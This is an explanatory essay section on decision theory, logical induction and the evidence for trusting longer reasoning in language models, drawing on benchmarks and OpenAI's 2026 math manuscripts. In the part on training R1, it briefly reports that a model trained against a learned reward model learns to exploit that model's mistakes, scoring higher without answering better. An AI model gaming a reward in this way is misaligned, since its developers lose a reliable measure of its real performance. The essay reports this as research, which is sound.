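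Sometimes the expert is you, after you have looked something up. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing, and expects to do better if the observation might change the choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as forerunners of this result.

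The proof is that whichever option is best without looking is still available after every possible observation. If you choose again after each observation, you do at least as well in every case, and so at least as well on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that picks the best tax system for each American state instead of one for the whole country. If it uses the same measure of success throughout, the total can't be lower than under a single system.

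Good's theorem assumes that:

- looking costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities;
- you choose the option with the highest expected payoff;
- you update by conditionalization, and know beforehand that you will;
- exactly one of the possible observations is true, and looking tells you which;
- looking doesn't affect anything that the success of your options depends on.

Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance at a clock can violate the fourth assumption. The clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 unmarked directions, and you can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you become 67% confident that the number is even, and you pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the ticket on odd. Either way you lose 60 cents, and you know this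 before you look. Looking therefore makes you something like the reversed expert, and you can't correct for it afterwards because you can't tell whether your evidence is "52, 53 or 54" or "51, 52 or 53".

Some philosophers would reply that you can always tell what your evidence is. Another objection is that a glance would leave you most confident of the middle position. If you were 80% confident of it, you would buy the right ticket and gain by looking. Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem is supposed to be a platitude, and it isn't one if it depends on a disputed theory of perception. They don't claim to have settled how perception works.

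Wolfgang Schwarz questions the proof with a version of Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take just that box and not the smaller prize beside it. You may look inside first, but if you did, you would take both the box and the smaller prize whatever you saw. If you are sure that you won't look, you are almost sure that the box is full. Good's formula uses that credence to calculate the value of looking, even though looking is a sign that the box is empty.

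A model that uses its longer run to find and read the relevant housing statute comes close to meeting Good's conditions, apart from the time this takes. If it only rereads the lease, it gains no information, so Good's theorem is no reason to expect an improvement.

### Deference on some questions only

Good's observer knows her own credences after looking. For experts like her, Value and Reflection are equivalent, as long as you defer to them about everything. But you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain and not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues call deferring only on particular questions local deference. You value an expert on a question if you would let her make every decision whose payoffs depend only on the answer. You reflect her on that question if you adopt her credence in each answer once you learn her credences.

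One of these two conditions can hold without the other even when the expert isn't modest. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.5. A quarter of the time, longer reasoning proves the claim, and a quarter of the time it disproves it. In the remaining half it ends at 0.6, although the claim is then true only half the time. You don't reflect this reasoner, because on learning that it ended at 0.6 you would stay at 0.5. Now suppose someone offers you a $1 ticket on the claim for 55 cents. Deciding by your own credence, you would refuse it. If you let the longer reasoning decide, then in four offers you would on average buy three times, gaining 45 cents twice and losing 55 cents once, for an average gain of 8.75 cents per offer. At every other price, too, you would do at least as well by letting the longer reasoning decide.

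The offer must not depend on where the reasoning ends. If a bookie offers a 55-cent ticket only when the longer run has a credence of 0.6, the run will buy a ticket worth 50 cents. Local deference doesn't cover that bet, because it depends on the run's credence as well as on the claim.

When you can see the longer answer before acting, you can correct it instead of just following or ignoring it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, imagine a forecaster whose credence in rain is always 0.6 or 0.4. You are certain that it will rain when she is at 0.6 and stay dry when she is at 0.4. You would rather have her bet for you than bet on your own credence of 0.5. But once you know she is at 0.6, you should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, which she would refuse. Likewise, a model whose longer reasoning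 is overconfident or underconfident in a known way can correct the final credence before acting.

Herrmann and colleagues apply Value to when people should delegate to AI systems, and find that total trust is rare in practice. Total trust is even more demanding if the system may have different values, because you must then agree with its preferences once you know what it believes and wants. They instead propose asking how well the system would do on average over the decisions it is likely to face. That can favor a system with some bad judgments or slightly different aims, as the ticket with a random price did. They add that a more capable agent may face different decisions from yours, for better or worse. For example, a long run that can send emails has more ways than a quick answer to help the tenant or do harm.

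But an overall average can hide a weakness. Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's accuracy on mathematics from 60% to 80% but lowers it from 95% to 85% on questions with irrelevant details, and the model gets equal numbers of each. It gets 82.5% right if it always reasons at length and 77.5% if it never does. If it defers to longer reasoning only on the mathematics, it gets 87.5%. The model will sometimes misjudge which kind of question it has, but if it misjudges both kinds equally often, deferring selectively is still more accurate than always deferring as long as it misjudges fewer than a third of the questions.

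Many decisions depend on both kinds of question. A model might be good at working out what a lease permits but poor at predicting what a landlord will do. A tenant deciding whether to move out could defer to the model's longer run on the legal question, but would have less reason to defer to it on whether the landlord would sue.

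## The logical inductor: provable trust in later beliefs

Conditionalization and Good's theorem concern new evidence, so they can't explain why rereading a lease would help. The ideal reasoner they describe already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then in standard logic that fact follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require you to be at least as confident of B as of A whenever A implies B, so you must be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, your credence that it is must be 0. Most people who haven't calculated the digit would say 10%, which is sensible but breaks these laws whether or not the digit is a 7. A bookie who has looked up the digit can make a sure profit from them, so by the Dutch book standard they are incoherent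 merely for not having done a long calculation. I. J. Good noticed this difficulty in 1950, well before he proved his theorem about free observations.

No computer could meet the standard either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no program can calculate credences that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. A program can at best produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on such credences. The program can never determine how close its latest guess is, or even whether the guess is too high or too low.

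### A market in mathematical claims

A logical inductor is a program that produces a series of this kind, but with sensible guesses along the way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner who writes down new credences every day, with more computing time each day than the day before. The paper treats each credence as a price. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner with credence 0.1 in the sentence will buy or sell shares at 10 cents.

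Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly lists theorems of arithmetic. By day n, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Each trader is a program that places orders based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Say the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves 1 + 1 = 2 on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can even profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but never shows which, then ten shares in each, bought at 20 and 30 cents, cost $5 in total and are together worth at least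 $10.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This is weaker than the Dutch book standard, since a trader may still win a limited amount from the reasoner's ignorance.

They also give an algorithm that meets this requirement. On day n it takes the first n programs from a list of all efficient traders, keeps each within a budget, and combines their orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Then it searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Those daily gains add up to less than $1, so no trader on the list can win without limit. Suitable prices always exist because traders' orders must change continuously with prices. A trader that would buy at a low price and sell at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

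Prices in the resulting market reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The prover can confirm each case only by running the program, which takes longer every time. A trader who kept buying "the output is 0, 1 or 2" for less than $1 would profit repeatedly, so the price of the nth case on day n must approach $1 as n grows, perhaps years before the prover confirms that case. For digits of π too remote for any efficient trader to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

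### Consulting a later day

To ask whether the inductor trusts its later beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues specify how much later with a deferral function f, which assigns to each day n a later day f(n) whose beliefs the inductor consults. The time needed to calculate f(n) must grow no faster than a fixed power of f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify, so the inductor can defer to the next day's beliefs or to those of a much later day.

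Let φₙ be the claim that the inductor considers on day n, taken from a list that an efficient program can write out. The theorem of no expected net update is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ))

where Pₙ is the price on day n, Eₙ is the average that the inductor expects on day n, and ≈ₙ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. In words, the inductor's present credence approaches the average of the credences it expects to have later. For an ideal reasoner who learns from evidence the two are exactly equal, which is known as the martingale property. A reasoner with this property can't predict the direction in which it will change its mind.

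The inductor may still expect a large change in price. If the prover will have settled a claim about a remote digit of π by day f(n), the claim's price that day will be close to either $1 or $0. The inductor gives a 10% chance to the price being near $1, so the expected price is 10 cents, the same as today's.

The theorem holds because a trader could profit from any lasting gap between today's price and the expected later price. Suppose a share in φ costs 30 cents today, but the market's expected price for day f(n) is 40 cents. The trader buys the share for 30 cents. It also sells, for 40 cents, a promise to pay whatever φ costs on day f(n). On that day, it sells the share at that day's price, uses the money to keep its promise, and is left with 10 cents.

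A reasoner can satisfy this condition and still have no reason to trust its later beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe such a reasoner in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Its credence in φ is 0.5, and it is sure that it will later work out whether φ is true and then become certain of the opposite. Its expected later credence is 0.5, as the condition requires, yet it would be foolish to let its later self decide anything. This reasoner is an extreme version of the reversed expert in the previous section.

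The self-trust theorem excludes this. Roughly, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

which has the same form as the Trust inequality. If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, then on that supposition it is already at least about 95% confident, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely.

The exact theorem differs in two ways. It uses multiplication in place of "given that", and it replaces the sharp threshold at p with a gradual one:

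Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind_δₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ))

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later credence is at most pₙ, 1 when it exceeds pₙ by at least a small amount δₙ, and rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ₙ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose the inductor assigns a 10% chance to its later credence in φ exceeding 0.95. The right side is then 0.095, so the inductor must assign a credence of at least about 0.095 to both φ being true and its later credence exceeding 0.95.

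A related theorem covers quantities that can take any value from 0 to 1, such as the worth of a bundle of goods. It yields a softened, long-run version of Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues proved that Total Trust is equivalent to valuing an expert, but their proof doesn't automatically apply here because the inductor's inequalities are only approximate.

Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove that it will never derive a contradiction. This rules out the stronger guarantee mathematicians had once hoped for, a system that could prove its own proofs reliable. The inductor avoids this result by using high credence instead of proof.

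### A sentence about its own price

The gradual threshold is there because of sentences like this one: "On day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents." Such a sentence is possible because the market is a computer program, and arithmetic can describe what programs do. Under full deference, as Reflection defines it, the inductor should adopt whatever credence it supposes it will have later. Here that would always be a mistake:

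| Later credence | The sentence is | Credence under full deference | Correct credence, given the later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | true | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | false | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | false | 0.6 | 0 |

Self-trust with a sharp threshold fails too. If the inductor supposes that its later credence will be above 0.5, the inequality requires a credence of at least 0.5 now, but the sentence is certainly false on that supposition. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's credence that both the sentence is true and its later price is 50 cents or more correctly approaches zero.

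The inductor has a reason not to defer here. Supposing an exact later credence gives it information that the later inductor couldn't have used. Elga's guru principle doesn't help, because it would have the later inductor take this information into account, which would change the later credence and so make the information false.

Another version of the sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders expect the price to be clearly below 50 cents, they buy, and if they expect it to be clearly above, they sell. Their orders push the price so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and the sentence looks about 80% likely to be true to any efficient trader.

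The inductor's credence in the sentence therefore depends on how precisely its later credence is specified. It is close to 0 conditional on the later credence being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional only on the later credence being extremely close to 0.5. The gradual threshold supplies only approximate information about the later credence, so the self-trust theorem remains true.

A language model can meet the same problem in plain English if it is asked, "Will your final answer to this question be no?" Whether it answers yes or no, it will be wrong. More reasoning can't help, although another model that predicted its final answer could answer the question correctly.

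### Guarantees without a date

Both theorems describe the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular day. Suppose someone replaced all of a logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 with nonsense, so that 1 + 1 = 2 cost 3 cents. The market would still be a logical inductor, and both theorems would still hold, because traders can win only a finite amount from one day of bad prices and the criterion forbids only unlimited winnings. The same would be true if the prices were nonsense for the first million days, so somebody who consults the inductor on one of those days may get terrible advice.

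There is also no general way to calculate when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. You could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the named one when the price is below $1 by more than the margin. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price settles somewhere below $1, so the second search succeeds. But logicians have proved that no program can decide provability for every sentence, so the program that names the days can't exist.

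Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, and their methods work well in practice. Mercier and colleagues reply that statisticians usually know how fast their errors shrink as the sample grows. When a program can only approach certain credences in the limit, there is no guarantee of how fast it will approach them.

Some claims may never have an outcome to compare the credences with. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers how to bet on statements that no amount of checking would settle. Testing such statements on larger and larger ranges of numbers can mislead. For example, "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any given limit. The paper concludes that neither a tradable share nor a scoring rule can work for all statements with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for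 every". A logical inductor still keeps its credences in such statements consistent with one another in the long run, but this doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Their algorithm finds each day's prices by trying possible sets of prices until one works. It also can't be directed to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so deferring to its later beliefs means waiting until it has worked more on everything. It therefore can't help a model decide whether a particular question is worth another thousand tokens.

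### What a language model lacks

The inductor's later beliefs can be trusted because every efficient trader has a chance to find fault with them. A language model gets no comparable scrutiny, since training corrects it on a finite set of problems and can leave simple patterns of error in place. If Claude Opus 4 had been 99% confident in its long answers to the fruit-counting questions, of which about 85 to 90% were right, a trader with the simple rule "bet against the long answer when the question includes irrelevant statistics" could have sold shares in those answers at 99 cents and gained an average of 9 to 14 cents a share.

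In a logical inductor, that rule would make money only until the prices adjusted. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can keep making the same mistake.

The inductor also has a prover that never makes a mistake, while a chain of thought has no such safeguard against its early mistakes. A model that runs a proof checker gets more reliable corrections, at least for claims the checker can handle.

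The inductor also lists its credences explicitly, as prices, and learns to predict them accurately. A model may do neither. If a user asks whether a tenant can leave early, and then whether the tenant must stay, the model may give credences that don't add up to 100%, and a trader could profit from the discrepancy. The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of days, so we can conclude little from it about a chain of thought that has to stop at a token limit.

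The self-trust theorem shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can trust its later reasoning without falling into paradox, which Good's theorem and Briggs's conditions could not show. It gives no reason to expect that any particular model's longer answer will be better. Finding out whether language models change their beliefs in the way the theorems describe takes experiments, which the section on forecasts and disputed opinions covers.

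### Later work on bounded reasoners

The logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that also doesn't assume logical omniscience. Its agents face a series of decisions, including bets on remote digits of π and games against other agents. Games are especially awkward for the classical theory because a player's opponents are trying to predict that player. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests a similar use for logical induction. A program that can read another program's code could form a credence about whether the other will cooperate before finding a proof either way.

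In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask for a form of the martingale property that holds at every step, whereas the inductor's holds only in the long run. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and once all twenty digits are known it is 78. The final estimate is well below the first, but nobody could have predicted the drop before calculating the digits.

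They express the requirement as

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it. An estimator that has seen only the smaller set should guess that its estimate after seeing the larger one will be the same as its estimate now.

An algorithm could meet this requirement trivially by repeating its present estimate whenever it has to predict its later one. So Christiano and colleagues also consider a more objective test of accuracy: whether the estimator's errors average to zero over a population of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For one family of problems, about the average product of related random quantities, they prove that computing an exactly accurate estimator of a simple (linear) kind is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. Approximate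 accuracy is easier, at least under certain assumptions about the predictors.

A language model asked to forecast its credence after an hour of reasoning could likewise simply repeat its current credence. That forecast satisfies the martingale property even if the reasoning would lower the credence nine times out of ten. To detect such a pattern, somebody has to run the longer reasoning on many questions and compare the results with the forecasts.

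## Mathematics with checkable answers

That comparison is easiest to run in mathematics, because a competition problem has one right answer and anyone with the answer key can mark thousands of attempts. Mathematics is also where longer reasoning has its best record.

### From worked steps to trained reasoning

In 2022, researchers found that language models did much better on complex problems if the prompt included a few worked examples or just told the model to think step by step. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, needed no new training because the same model just wrote more before it answered. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites it as one of the advances behind later reasoning models.

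OpenAI's o1 popularized training models to reason this way. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against the compute it used to answer. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, describes the relationship as linear gains in accuracy from exponentially more compute. If doubling the compute adds five points, for example, adding 25 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the original compute. On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%.

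The accuracy of R1-Zero, a model trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam during training, as its responses grew longer. This result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because training was also changing the model.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used budget forcing to vary how long the same model reasoned. In one example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", skips one, gets 2 and tries to stop. The software blocks the stop and inserts "Wait", and the model spells the word out again and finds all 3.

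On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, budget forcing raised the score from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. The gains flattened by the sixth time the model was blocked from stopping, and blocking it too often sent it into loops. The inserted word also seems to matter. On 198 PhD-level science questions, blocking the stop twice without inserting anything lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 55.1%, while inserting "Wait" each time raised it to 59.6%. These differences amount to four or five questions, but they suggest that some of the benefit comes from prompting the model to reconsider, not only from the extra tokens.

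### A logic task at four settings

A newer experiment gives much clearer results. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, generated lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffled them, and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same questions at four levels of reasoning effort:

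| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 people | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 people | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0 | 67.0% | 0 |
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 | 64.5% | 3,623 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 | 85.0% | 10,230 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 | 94.0% | 15,130 |

On lists of up to 1,024 people, moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Here the accuracy totals are enough to show which answer to trust when the two disagree, though they usually aren't. Low effort got only 2.3% of the questions wrong, so it can have changed at most 2.3 right answers per 100 questions to wrong ones. In that case, it must have corrected 22.9 wrong answers. So when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the low-effort answer at least 91% of the time. For high effort, the same calculation gives more than 99%.

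On the longest lists, which had 2,048 people, low-effort reasoning did slightly worse than no reasoning, but high-effort reasoning did far better than either. A model that went back to answering without reasoning because low effort didn't help would have missed this gain.

Jiang and Zhai also tested reworded lists, in which some statements took the form "Bob is behind Amy". With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy on these lists was 67.5% with no reasoning, 53.0% at low effort and 65.0% at high effort (guessing gets 50%). Low-effort responses averaged 910 tokens, for lists of more than 2,000 statements. These lists differed from the shorter ones in presentation as well as length, so length may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. But the model's nearly perfect record on shorter lists would have been a poor guide to how far to trust its longer reasoning on these.

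Long reasoning can also fail to produce an answer. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, the open model Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.0% of the questions correctly in their original wording and ran out of tokens on the rest. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved one of 300 logic puzzles with no reasoning and 81 at the highest effort. That 27% was the best any model did when asked directly. However, 35% of requests at the highest effort failed before returning an answer. A model that defers to a longer run should therefore keep its quick answer in case the run never finishes.

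### What the reward favors

Longer reasoning works well in mathematics partly because developers train models on problems that a program can mark. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 solutions to each question. A program then rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for following the required format. For programming problems, it could compile the code and run tests. It gave no reward for the steps in between. The training algorithm compared each solution with the other 15 by calculating

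Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is the reward for solution i. Training makes the text of solutions with a positive score more likely, and the text of those with a negative score less likely.

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every solution scores zero, so the model learns only from questions it solves some of the time.

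This scheme doesn't reward length. But on a hard problem, a chain that checks its arithmetic or tries a second method is more likely to reach the right answer, so training reinforces those behaviors, which take more tokens. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. When DeepSeek raised the response limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, both length and accuracy jumped.

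The reward depends only on the answer at the end of the chain of thought. Training therefore pushes that answer towards being right, and improves the quick answer only as a side effect.

A chain of reasoning in which two errors cancel out also earns the same reward as one with no errors, and a guess on a yes-or-no question earns the reward half the time. Confidence doesn't affect the reward either, so a model gains nothing by accurately saying that it is 60% sure. This kind of training can therefore make longer answers more accurate without making the model's stated confidence in them more reliable.

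What a model learns this way can carry over to new wordings. Jiang and Zhai used the same algorithm to train the small model Qwen3.5-9B on ordering questions that didn't contain the phrases "in front of" and "behind". Its accuracy on questions with those phrases rose from 55.6% to 81.2%. Versions trained to imitate correct answers stayed below 57%, but their data and training budgets were different, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. Even the improved model often changed its answer when the longest lists were reworded.

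### The arithmetic of many attempts

A single chain of reasoning that keeps growing eventually exceeds the model's context window. When Muennighoff and colleagues let their model use up to 512 steps, this happened on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Making several separate attempts avoids that limit but requires a way to choose among their answers.

A verifier checks an answer without relying on the reasoning that produced it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct solution. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the model succeeds about 88% of the time. This result requires the attempts to be independent. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but it does no better with 20 attempts than with one.

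Without a verifier, the model can take a majority vote. On a question with two options, if each attempt is right with probability p, a vote of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If p is 0.6, the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If p is 0.4, it is right only 35.2% of the time, and more votes make both effects stronger:

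| Attempts | Majority vote, each 60% likely to be right | Majority vote, each 40% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 21 | 82.6% | 17.4% |

More compute therefore amplifies whatever tendency the model already has, unless something checks the answer. A benchmark average can hide this. If 80 questions are of the first kind and 20 are of the second, the average rises from 56% with one attempt to about 70% with 21 attempts, even though the model becomes much more likely to be wrong on the second kind.

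Voting helped o1 far more in some subjects than in others. A vote of 64 attempts raised its AIME score from 74% to 83%, but raised its score on PhD-level science questions only from 77.3% to 78.0%. On the biology questions among them, its score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference too small to prove much. Question format probably explains part of the contrast. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts tend to scatter, and the right answer can win with well under half the votes. The science questions offer four options, and a tempting wrong option can collect most of the votes.

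Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model submits the first answer it accepts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something, but don't change this share. On harder problems, where each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the share falls to about 17%.

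Imperfect checks can still be valuable. OpenAI tested a model descended from o1 on programming problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, allowing it to submit 50 programs per problem. Submitting programs at random would have scored 156 points on average. When OpenAI chose them using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function, the model scored 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. That run needed no selection method because the contest's own judging checked the programs.

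The same reasoning applies to a single chain that keeps reconsidering its answer. If the model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, each reconsideration is little better than another vote, and the next section describes chains that lose a correct answer in this way. Mathematics often allows a check within the chain. A model that gets x = 3 as the solution to an equation can substitute 3 for x, which is usually easier than solving the equation. This check isn't fully independent, because a model that has misread the equation may well use the misread version again.

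### The October 2026 manuscripts

Research problems in mathematics have no answer key, and the answer is usually a proof. Scientific American reported in 2025 that AI systems had until that year failed badly at problems like those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which require written proofs several pages long. Research proofs are even harder to mark, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that they are difficult to verify without expert review. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

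On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of these problems and special cases for another 27%. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

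About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but somebody still has to check that this is the statement in the paper. For example, a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem might assert that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

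A proof of a false statement won't compile, so the more likely problem is that the code proves a true statement weaker than the paper's. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

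Where the code does match, the reader has much less to check. One of the papers, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but the statement of its main theorem takes nine lines of Lean and uses a standard library's definition of the function. But a reader would have to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the company Axiom formalized the right statement when it proved the classification of finite simple groups.

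The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, and a proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. By October 10, another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics.

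Five weeks after the release, Xena counted only three withdrawn papers. That is less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without code, an impressive record for unchecked reasoning, though there may be errors nobody has found yet. The withdrawals also show why errors in long reasoning aren't independent, since everything built on a false step fails with it.

When a model produces a complete Lean proof, a separate program checks the result, so the model and its users no longer need to defer to three hours of reasoning. They still depend on that reasoning for a paper without a Lean proof, until an expert has read the paper.

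### Subjects without a verifier

Software tests provide a similar check for coding agents, as the section on reasoning effort discusses. Most other work has no comparable check, either in training or when the model answers.

DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests using learned reward models, neural networks that predict what people would prefer. It avoided them for reasoning problems because the model being trained learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, scoring higher without answering better. Even for general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, since longer use could lead to the same exploitation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems with checkable answers, and it was limited at writing and open-ended questions. When OpenAI had people compare an early version of o1 with GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1 for mathematics, coding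 and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

GPT-5.4 allows a more direct comparison. On the ordering questions with up to 1,024 people, going from no reasoning to low effort removed nine-tenths of its errors. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) made the same change when the model was grading responses. Agreement with the reference scores rose from 0.701 to 0.760, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, closing about a fifth of the gap to perfect agreement. Higher effort added little. Perfect agreement may be out of reach if the graders who set the scores would disagree among themselves. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, then recovered at higher settings.

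Results on word meanings are similar. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify which sense of a word a sentence used. GPT-5.5 improved only from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at the highest, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% at low effort to 92.9% at high. The much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%, so longer reasoning can still help in a subject without a verifier when a model's quick answers contain more mistakes.

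Longer reasoning helps least when the model has failed to take in the evidence. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of 85 visual tasks, raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the highest effort increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold, but the number of tasks it solved rose only from two to nine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The models missed details in the images, and further reasoning did not supply them.

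Longer reasoning can still help with pictures. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on images of mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15 with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. The Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting, and one of them dropped from 6 to 2 when it reasoned at low effort. Longer reasoning can therefore help one model much more than another on the same questions, so a model's own record is a better guide than the subject to whether longer reasoning will help.

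## Reasoning past a correct answer

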